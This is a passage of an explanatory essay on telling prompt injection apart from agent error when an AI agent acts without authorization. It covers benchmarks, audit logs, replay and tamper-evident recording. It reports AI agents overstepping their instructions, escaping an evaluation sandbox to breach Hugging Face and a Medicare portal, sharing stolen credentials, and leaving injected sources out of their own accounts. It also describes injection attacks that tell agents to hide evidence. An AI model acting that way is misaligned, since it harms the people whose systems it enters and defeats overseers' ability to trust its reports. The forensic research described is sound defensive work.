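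### Ten thousand invoices

The table applies this to the plumber's invoice. Of 10,000 payments, 9,850 are honest, 100 result from an injection and 50 are mistakes by the agent. All the figures are invented, and the attackers are assumed to be outsiders, not the plumber.

| What someone can establish about the payment | Honest (cases A and B) | Injected (case C) | Agent's mistake (case D) | Share injected |
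|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was for the amount on the invoice | 9,850 | 100 | 50 | 1% |
| The user had never paid that account before | 985 | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| The account isn't the plumber's | 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| The account belongs to another supplier with an invoice in the inbox | 0 | 1 | 45 | 2% |
| The account belongs to a stranger to the user | 0 | 99 | 5 | 95% |

A new payee is weak evidence of an attack, because honest payments to new accounts are much more common than attacks. Learning that the account isn't the plumber's shows that the user didn't authorize the payment, but not why it went wrong, since a third of the 150 payments in that row are the agent's mistakes. The last two rows separate the attacks from the mistakes almost perfectly, but only someone who knows about the user's other suppliers can tell which row applies, and a bank usually doesn't know about them.

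Even the payment into a stranger's account in the bottom row proves less than it appears to. A forger could cause the same payment by replacing the printed account number, without writing any instruction. A user could also send money to an accomplice and then blame the agent, which is a separate problem of proof. The payment is good evidence that someone wanted the money to go there, but it does little to show how they arranged it.

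### Unauthorized effects without an attacker

How often agents overstep without an attacker is partly a question for experiment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task has what they call an authorization contract:

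$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

In this formula, $I$ is the principal's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of actions outside the authorization. A model judges completion and overstepping separately, so an agent can complete the task and still fail by overstepping. In one run, the principal asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent published sensitive code in a forum reply, then reported the correct fix. Someone who saw the post could easily have mistaken it for a leak arranged by an attacker.

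The test environment leaves the unauthorized path open to measure what agents choose to do, not what software stops them from doing. A simulated principal answers questions but doesn't volunteer where the limits are. Every task includes some pressure to overstep. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds. Five come from the principal's own instructions or settings, such as a vague request or an old instruction that no longer applies. The other nine come from the surroundings, including a shortcut that is easier than the permitted route, a tempting item next to the one the agent should handle, and two kinds of malicious injection.

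The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. These 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs, and the agent overstepped in 19.2% of them. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's toolkit, overstepped in 10.5% of its runs, and the worst, GLM 5.3 in the same toolkit, in 26.6%. Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) also contained an unauthorized action, so completing the task did not show that the agent had stayed within its authority. The overall rate of overstepping was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

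For the Bayesian argument, the most useful result comes from 87 matched pairs of tasks. Both versions of a pair have the same instruction and the same unauthorized action, but one contains a malicious injection and the other a benign pressure. Agents took the unauthorized action in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the benign pressure, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.002). The direction was the same for all four models. Since the effect is the same in both versions, dividing one rate by the other gives a likelihood ratio:

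$$\frac{0.176}{0.235} \approx 0.75$$

In these tasks, someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should lower the probability of injection from 50% to about 43% after learning that the agent's action had an unauthorized effect.

It would be wrong to apply the 0.75 to the plumber's invoice. The injections were static, and adaptive attacks would raise the numerator. The researchers also derived the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so 23.5% is surely higher than the rate for routine errands. The "benign" cases can also involve a third party. In some, a person without authority presents an unauthorized action as reasonable or urgent, so someone else's text still steers the agent, though without malice. The pairs do show that the ratio can be close to 1, or below it, for effects that an agent is already inclined to cause.

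A second set of 91 pairs tested whether agents overstep less often when the unauthorized action is harmful. In one version the action did direct damage, such as a financial loss or a breach of privacy, and in the other it did none. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly held back when an action would hurt its principal, overstepping in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 24.4% of the harmless ones. If agents in general did this, harm would be a good sign that someone else was behind the action.

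Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The association held after adjusting for model, harness, effort and task type, but Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as causal without studies of real users.

The benchmark also detects only the unauthorized actions listed in advance, so agents may have overstepped in ways it missed. Its runs lasted at most five minutes, and its 44 source cases came from public, English-language reports, which favor failures that somebody noticed. The automated judge is a smaller concern because a human who checked 100 runs agreed with it about overstepping in 97.

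### The Medicare portal

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show the same thing outside a test environment. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

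In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had taken patient records or credentials, deleted anything or established lasting access.

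A security analyst who saw only these traces would probably suspect a criminal testing the way in before a larger theft, since a careful intruder might write a test file and read it back. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers" and "took actions we did not intend". On that account, nobody inside or outside the company asked for the break-in.

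The explanation comes from the company with the most to lose from a worse one, and outsiders can't yet check it against an official finding. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. The government also had no competing interpretation of the effects, because its own systems had failed to detect the breach. It learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email of 10 September, almost 12 weeks later.

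### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face saw the effects as they happened. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It published a disclosure on 16 July, having already reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

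OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is the fullest first-hand account. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in what should have been an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. From 8 July they found a way onto the public internet, and several inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls these actions unintended and a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation, and a shorter OpenAI summary describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can try to do well on a test in ways that defeat the test's purpose.

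Asking who benefits would have misled an investigator in this case. The investigator might have suspected a criminal, because stolen credentials and private code are worth money, or someone at OpenAI who wanted to cheat, because test answers would improve the scores of its models. Neither company believes either explanation. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's own technical analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

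The trail of effects was somewhat useful, because an agent's search for one test's answers reveals a good deal about its aim. But an agent following a dishonest employee's order to find the answers would have left much the same trail. The same problem arises between agents. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board the agents had improvised, where others could use them. Hugging Face's servers would record a login with one of these credentials the same way whether the agent had found the credential itself or acted on another agent's post.

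These incidents also change what we can infer from later ones. When software could break into a government portal only if a person directed it to, an intrusion was strong evidence that someone intended it. As agents become able to break in while doing an ordinary task, $P(E \mid M)$ rises, and an intrusion becomes weaker evidence that anyone intended it.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Hugging Face's difficulty was that the evidence was split. It had records of what the agents did, while OpenAI had records of which runs had produced those actions. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two. They use "agent attribution" in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this debate, to mean finding the operator who deployed the agent. Most capable agents run on a model that a vendor hosts, so each step of the agent's work passes through the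 vendor's systems and leaves a log entry under somebody's account. The method depends on getting something recognizable into that log:

1. A victim reports an agent's behavior to an authorized investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The investigator puts a distinctive marker in content the agent will read. It might be an invented reference code in a support message or an unusual file name on a server.
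2. The investigator notes the time $\tau$ at which the agent reads the content, and sends the marker to each participating vendor with a narrow window $[\tau - \delta, \tau + \delta]$.
3. The vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window for the marker.
4. The vendor gets a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account holder itself, or pass the result to the investigator for legal process.

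The marker reaches the model by the same route as an injection, but it contains no instruction, so the agent has nothing to obey.

If the agent accepts messages, as a customer-service bot does, the investigator can write to it. Otherwise the investigator must predict where the agent will go next and leave markers there. A wrong guess produces no match, which wastes effort but doesn't incriminate anyone.

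A random code works best, as long as it reaches the log intact. In the experiments, the search found every code that Chocron and colleagues had put into conversations or test servers' responses. But some agents clean up or summarize a page before the model receives it, which can remove the code, and a voice agent may mishear one. When a language model first extracted a web page's content, the most durable visible codes still reached the log more than 60% of the time.

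An alternative is to use properties of the content as the marker instead of an exact string. The investigator secretly picks $k$ properties from a long list, such as an angry tone or a certain page layout, and works them into the content. The vendor then uses a classifier to find sessions with at least $m$ of the $k$ properties. No single property is unusual, but the combination may be. The table gives the results for $k = 5$ when operators did nothing to remove the markers.

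| Setting | Properties required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The error rates for conversations and web pages are precise because they come from about 180,000 unmarked conversations and 200,000 unmarked pages. However, a language model wrote the conversations. The rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to find.

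Even with a 1.5% error rate, most matches will be wrong if many conversations are active in the window. If there are 10,000 and one of them is the right one, the search will wrongly match about 150, so any given match has less than a 1% chance of being correct. The ranking helps, and so would repeating the search with fresh properties each time. If the errors in each round are independent, about two wrong conversations would match in two rounds running and almost certainly none in three. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a conversation that happens to resemble one set of properties may well resemble the next. A random code avoids nearly all of these false matches because it has almost no chance of appearing in an unrelated conversation.

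The protocol also assumes that the vendor keeps logs for long enough, searches them honestly and does not warn the account holder. It does not work for agents whose operators run a model on their own computers. Because a false match could get an innocent customer suspended, Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorized parties, keep a record of those requests, and have someone review each match before taking action.

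### What an account does not show

A successful search identifies only the account that ran the agent, which was the same in all four invoice cases. Chocron and colleagues' examples of unintended harm include an agent that harasses customers because guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, a badly configured agent that overwhelms another company's service, and an agent that steals data after reading an injected instruction on a web page. Tracing any of these agents would lead to an account whose holder had not wanted the harm, but tracing a swindler's agent would also lead to an account. Finding the account is about equally likely under all of these explanations, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of what the holder wanted.

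The account holder may not be the principal. Someone who pays a plumber through a shopping or banking app usually has no account with the model's vendor. The app's developer has one, and thousands of customers' agents may run under it. A match would give the investigator the developer's name, and the developer would have to work out which customer's agent had read the marker. If a thief had used the developer's stolen access key, the match would still lead to the developer, who would be another victim of the thief.

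The search is still worth doing because it identifies who can stop the agent and who holds the record of what it read. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the intrusion this way over that July weekend, it might have reached OpenAI days earlier, but it would still have had to ask whether anyone there had meant the agents to do it.

### Effects that do discriminate

An effect distinguishes between possible sources of an instruction when it contains something that only one of them could have supplied or would have wanted. The random code in a tracing marker is an extreme example of information with a single source, and an account number is a weaker one. An agent writing eight random digits would hit a particular stranger's account about once in 100 million attempts, so a payment to that account almost certainly means the agent got the number from somewhere. If the user never had the number,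 the agent got it from a source other than the user.

That isn't enough, because in case B the plumber's number also comes from outside and the payment is honest. The effect also has to be one the user wouldn't have wanted. Money in the account of someone with no connection to the plumber meets both conditions, which is why the bottom row of the invoice table reaches 95%. Deleted files meet neither condition very well, because they contain no information from an attacker and agents delete things unprompted. The same is true of a wrong quantity, an overlong search through private folders, or a break-in at a site that might hold the answer to a question.

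A combination of steps can help show who instructed an agent even when no single step does. AgentSentry describes an attack in which a calendar entry contained instructions to forward unread email to an outsider and then delete the evidence. A confused agent might forward the wrong message, and an overeager one might delete some email, but it is much harder to explain why either would do both, in that order, to one outsider's advantage. A user who wanted the email sent would also have little reason to hide the evidence. The probabilities of the individual errors don't simply multiply, though, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may make several related errors.

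The most informative effects may be those that recur across unrelated people. One household might receive ten pumps because of a slip or a change of mind. If 40 unrelated households each receive ten pumps in a week, and all their agents had visited the same repair forum, an instruction planted on the forum is by far the most likely explanation. A fault in a widely used model could also produce 40 identical mistakes, but it would affect agents that had never visited the forum and would not affect agents on other models. Only someone who sees many cases, such as a payment company, a large retailer or a model vendor, can make that comparison.

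The effects of a careful attacker's instruction may not reveal who gave it. For example, a dishonest seller could plant a line that gets a homeowner's agent to choose the seller's $205 pump over a rival's $200 pump. The homeowner asked for one pump at about that price and gets one. The seller gains a sale, as any seller would, and the purchase would be almost as likely without the planted line.

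## Can audit logs settle the question afterwards?

The line that steered the homeowner's agent to the $205 pump may leave no trace in the purchase, but it could still be in the agent's audit log, the stored record of what the agent received, decided and did. Similarly, the bank's record of the plumber's payment looks the same in all four cases, but a full log would show where the account number came from: the user's request in case A, the invoice's payment details in case B, a line addressed to AI systems in case C, and another supplier's invoice in case D.

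### What the log has to hold

| Record | What it would show about the plumber's payment | Why a substitute won't do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, as it arrived | Whether the user named an account or an amount | The user and the agent may each misreport it later |
| Every outside text, with its origin and time | Which document contained the account number | The sender or site owner may have changed the text since |
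| The exact context before each step | Whether the model had received the planted line when it chose to pay | The harness may have shortened or summarized a document first |
| The tool call, with all its arguments | What the agent asked the bank to do | The agent's closing message may leave it out |
| The result of the call | Whether the payment went through | A proposed payment may have failed |
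| The permissions in force | The limits at that moment, and any approval | The user may have changed the settings since |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry for one tool call. The entry links the call to a session, a plan and a permission token, labels the inputs by origin, and names the version of the policy that allowed the call. It also contains a hash of the context, which an investigator can use to check that a stored copy is genuine. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so someone still has to keep the copy. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine on recent agent incidents argues that a separate policy layer should make and record the decision to allow an action, because the model's own reasoning is not an independent record.

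Auditors can answer quite detailed questions with a good log. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) works through a run in which the user asked an agent to read a file about a change of address and update her account. The file also contained an instruction to make a transfer, with the attacker's account number but not the amount. The agent had to find the amount by looking up one of the user's subscriptions in her transaction history. The log shows that the recipient came from the planted instruction and the amount from the harmless transaction history.

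*AgentTracer* (2026) aims to automate this work. Starting from an event such as a deleted file, it looks for the document that contained the injection, the tool call that fetched the document, and the steps in between. It assumes that the log contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning and all tool records, and that the attacker couldn't alter any of them. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that without a record of how the agent reached its decision, it is hard to tell injection from ordinary malfunction afterwards, which is the difference between cases C and D of the plumber's invoice.

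### What OpenClaw leaves behind

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk made before and after each of a series of actions to find what each action left behind.

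Much of the necessary evidence survives in the logs. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session with the user's messages, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result, which are linked by a shared identifier. Messages from Telegram also include the sender's name and account number there. If someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so an investigator can often still read it.

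OpenClaw's runtime logs don't last as long, because it deletes log files older than 24 hours when its logging system starts. These logs can list the tools the model had available, which the transcript doesn't reliably preserve. A tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript also suggests that someone edited the transcript. A user who notices on Monday that Friday's payment went to the wrong account may already have lost these logs.

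OpenClaw also doesn't store the exact context it assembles for each step from the conversation, instructions, memory files and sometimes a summary of earlier messages. An investigator can partly reconstruct this context from what the agent read and wrote, but not if the user edited one of those files directly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the assembled context as the second-fastest type of AI evidence to disappear, after the working memory of the chips that run the model. Unless someone logs the context at the time, it usually disappears with the request.

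The transcript may contain the model's reasoning, but OpenClaw can record only what the model's provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert found that providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries, along with encrypted data that the investigator can't read. They considered the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but a summary may omit the sentence that showed why the agent chose one account number over another.

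OpenClaw's main agent can start a subagent for part of a task, and the subagent's transcript records the main agent's instructions as messages from the user, so even the label "user" needs checking. If the main agent had followed the planted line in the invoice and told a subagent to pay the attacker's account, the subagent's transcript would look like case A. An investigator has to match session identifiers and also read the main agent's transcript to find the real source.

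Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action into one of four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. Case A fits the first class and case B the second. Case C doesn't clearly fit any of them, because no class covers actions that follow instructions in a third party's text. The classification measures how much freedom the agent took, which doesn't determine whose instruction it followed.

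The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software changes quickly. The same request can also leave different evidence. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. A missing scheduled job therefore doesn't prove that the user never asked for a reminder.

### Correct answers without evidence

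Someone also has to read the log, and that reader may be another language model. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested how well such readers keep to the evidence. They used saved runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which agents had to list the inputs they relied on before each tool call, using short labels such as "in-3". They took 96 runs, chosen without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. In each run they looked for one action and one value in it to examine, such as a recipient's account number, and 64 runs had a suitable value.

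Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered three questions about each case:

1. Does the value appear in the user's genuine request?
2. Which earlier outside records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The answer to the third question is the set

$$J = H \cap \{m(b) : b \in B\}$$

Here $H$ is the set of records that contain the value, $B$ is the set of labels the agent cited, and $m$ is a table that matches each label to a record. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account listed on it, and cited "in-3". The account number appears in the bill, but only the table shows that "in-3" refers to the bill. A reader without the table should answer that the evidence is insufficient.

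The table was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, for example, the agent had left out the citation field, or no earlier record contained the value. The results for the 28 were:

| Reader | Table supplied? | Correctly declined to answer | Gave a supported answer | Made an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
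| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, so it could read the logs well. But it made an unsupported claim about the agent's citation in 26 of the 28 cases. Of those claims, 22 were correct guesses, which a test that compared its answers only with the truth would have counted as successes. Adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49 of 64, but it raised the number that the evidence justified from 26 to 49.

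Guessing what the agent relied on is risky in a dispute. An agent that pays the account listed on a bill has usually relied on the bill. But the parties disagree because one of them thinks this run was unusual, and what usually happens can't settle whether it was.

Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem, because Luna and Sonnet made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases. Replacing the labels with random strings reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. An ordinary program that searched for the value and looked up the labels handled all 64 cases correctly, declining to answer where the evidence was missing. It makes sense to use a program when a question needs only matching and lookup. The models made mistakes even with the table, and 15 of each model's 64 answers differed from what the evidence justified.

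Yun and colleagues removed the table themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real logs lack one. It covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with no human investigators. A citation records only what the agent claimed to rely on, even when the table makes its meaning clear.

The researchers applied fixed rules about what the user had authorized to the larger set of 694 runs behind the experiment, most of which had an attack planned. They found an incident in 23 runs and none in 394, but could not resolve the other 277 (40%). The difficulty was probably in deciding what the user had permitted, which even a complete record of the agent's work doesn't establish. Missing logs are unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers had kept the prompts, responses and tool records. Attacks don't explain it either, because 21 of the 48 runs with no attack were also unresolved.

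Only three of the 23 incidents had a recorded link to an earlier input that qualified as a possible source. The researchers also tried to test a suspected source by removing it and running the agent again. One case was eligible, and the incident did not recur in two runs with the text removed or in two with everything unchanged, so the test does not show whether the text had an effect. Even an action that an agent repeats half the time will be absent from both of two runs a quarter of the time.

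### The agent's own account

An agent may explain itself in its reasoning, in its closing message or when someone questions it later. In a further test by Yun and colleagues, planted text led to four incidents. Each time, the agent listed its inputs for its first unauthorized action but left out the record containing that text, although in two of the four it had cited the record earlier. Four incidents on one task are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can omit the most important source even when it has to name its sources in advance.

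Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested a related problem on a much larger scale. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a sentence in the model's reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The obvious choice normally appeared more than 99% of the time, but with the planted sentence it appeared between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason given. They then asked the models why it was missing.

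| Model | Admitted an absurd reason (hatred of humans) | Admitted a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

When they didn't admit it, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. These rates may not carry over to injections, because the sentence was in the model's own reasoning. In a small comparison where the same sentence was in the user's prompt, a model attributed the omission to the user's request. A model might likewise be more likely to mention an instruction it had read in an invoice.

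But an attacker can also tell the agent to conceal the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply concealed it. One injection, for example, made an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages. These results show that a normal final reply is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The success rates don't predict how often such attacks happen, because the contestants knew more about the agents than most real attackers would.

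Agents' statements about what they are about to do are more reliable. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker in a simulator and compared their stated decisions with their moves. The two differed only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The reasoning behind the decisions was less reliable. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, the model contradicted a rule it had just restated. An agent's statement that it will pay a certain account is therefore good evidence of what it was about to do, but weaker evidence of why.

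The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping in the log. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents sometimes questioned a tool's result in their reasoning and then passed it on to the user without a warning. An investigator with only the final message would miss that doubt. For the plumber's payment, though, the most natural explanation is "I paid the account for the invoice, as you asked", and an agent could write that in all four cases.

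### Replaying the run

An investigator can test an explanation by rerunning the agent. The live counterfactual tests do this before a call goes through, while the context is still available. After an incident, the investigator has to rebuild the context from the log.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool for finding the step at which a run went wrong:

1. The tool picks a step, restores the context the agent had at that point and keeps all earlier actions as they were.
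2. The same model chooses again and continues to the end of the task. The tool repeats this many times, because the model may choose differently each time.
3. The tool counts how many of the new runs end badly, and compares that share with what actually happened.
4. It does the same for every other step.

Take Shah's example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing an injection and issues a refund. With invented figures, the results might be:

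| Step from which the agent runs again | New runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 40% |
| Decides to give a refund | 40% |
| Calls the refund tool | 100% |
| Writes a confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision only because an agent that restarts from the lookup also has to make the decision again. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, which he calls the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision. Blaming the call to the refund tool would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided by then.

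If a failure happens only when two errors occur together, rerunning one step at a time gives each error the full blame. Shah's tool can divide the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example where two steps shared the blame equally, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. The total was 0.909, compared with the correct 0.91.

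The alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the faulty step, but on a benchmark Shah cites, the best such method was right only about 14% of the time. Shah tested his own tool only on artificial examples with known answers, so nobody yet knows how much better it would do on real incidents. The tool also finds only the step at which the agent committed itself. If that step was the decision to give a refund, the finding doesn't show whether the planted line, the customer's genuine complaint or chance tipped the decision. The tool can also replace a tool result or edit the history, which would test the planted line directly, but duplicated instructions and necessary facts cause the same trouble for that test as for the live ones.

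Replay also requires the same model and environment. Shah found that a model run locally with a fixed random seed replayed exactly, but hosted models may not. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may have updated or withdrawn the model before anyone investigates. They want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version and settings produced an action. Shah's method doesn't cover tools with real effects, since an investigator can't keep sending real payments.

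A replay can look reliable without matching the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each. They used a fixed program instead of a model to remove the model's randomness. The copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

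An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing final results wouldn't have helped either, because all the runs reached the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who relies on a replay to report how often an unchanged replay matches the original. They note that Shah names such a measure but reports no figure for it.

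### Recording outside the agent's reach

All of these methods assume that the log can be trusted. But many agents can change files on the computer they run on, which could include the log, and the company that keeps the log may have a reason to hide what happened. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the parties under suspicion produce the record. It proposes placing recorders outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task.

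Each recorder numbers its entries and links each one to the one before with a hash. In a simple version,

$$h_i = \text{Hash}(h_{i-1}, i, e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$. If someone deletes entry 7, the numbers jump from 6 to 8, and the hash of entry 8 no longer matches its predecessor. Someone in control of the recorder could recalculate all the later hashes, so the design also publishes fingerprints of the log continuously in a public record that nobody can rewrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a similar record, anchored to a blockchain, that a neutral party could check in a dispute between two organizations.

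Sequence numbers help because a dishonest operator may prefer to remove an entry rather than change it, and an ordinary hash shows only that the existing entries haven't changed. But the numbers can reveal a missing entry only if a recorder handled the action. If an agent sends a message through a channel that no recorder covers, the log will have no gap. A recorder can also write a false entry with the correct number, which only an independent record, such as the bank's, might expose.

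HANSARD labels outside text by origin as it enters, and the agent can't change the label later. It stores the agent's explanations too, but doesn't treat them as evidence of cause. It then limits each finding to what the evidence supports:

| Level | Evidence | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log from one recorder, with proof that nothing is missing from the recorded channels | A description of what happened |
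| E2 | E1, plus replays with a stated margin of error | A claim about cause |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders in separate organizations | A claim that names a responsible person or company |

The operator has to prepare for the higher levels before anything goes wrong, because no later investigation can get beyond E0 without a sealed log. A sealed log on the user's side could show that the planted line reached the agent before it paid the plumber, but investigators would need replays to claim that the line caused the payment. To name the plumber, they would also need matching records from another organization, such as the mail service. That standard is sensible for a serious accusation, but few people would do this much work over a $300 invoice.

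Sardianos and colleagues also worry that someone could spread a harmful act over several agents so that removing any one of them changes nothing, which they call attribution laundering. Let $v(S)$ be how far the probability of the harm falls when a replay removes the agents in $S$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the agents. They define

$$\rho = \frac{v(\mathcal{A}) - \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} v(\{a\})}{v(\mathcal{A})}$$

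If either of two agents would have sent the money without the other, removing one has no effect but removing both prevents the payment, so $\rho = (1 - 0)/1 = 1$. If the payment needed both agents, removing either one prevents it, and $\rho = (1 - 2)/1 = -1$. A value near 1 is a reason for the investigator to examine the group, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since engineers often add a spare agent in case the first one fails.

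HANSARD's developers describe it as "an architecture, not a system". They report no field test, haven't calibrated $\rho$ and don't know whether the recording would be affordable at normal volumes. Its replays also need details that providers of closed models may not supply. Sardianos and colleagues say investigators may have to give up E2 where a provider can change the model without notice. Many commercial agents run on such models, so an investigator could often describe to a high standard what happened but be unable to claim what caused it.

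### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes systems used for credit scoring and recruitment. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. Article 19 covers keeping those logs, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Sardianos and colleagues add that Article 26(6) requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which they consider short given how long intrusions can go unnoticed and lawsuits can take.

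These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, an assistant that pays household bills would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules would not stop its developer from deleting the logs after a day.

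## Who must prove an injection when the principal disowns the action?

If nobody kept the log, the user's word may be the only evidence in a dispute over the plumber's payment. A user who says "I never asked for that" may be the victim in case C, but may also have asked for exactly that payment and now regret it, or have sent money to a friend and hope the bank will return it. Injections do happen and are often invisible to a human reader, so a user can easily claim one falsely. A real victim can have trouble supporting the claim if the planted text has since disappeared.

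The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Yun and colleagues found that even good records can leave it unsettled. The closest precedents are criminal trials in which the defendant blamed malware.

### The Trojan horse defense

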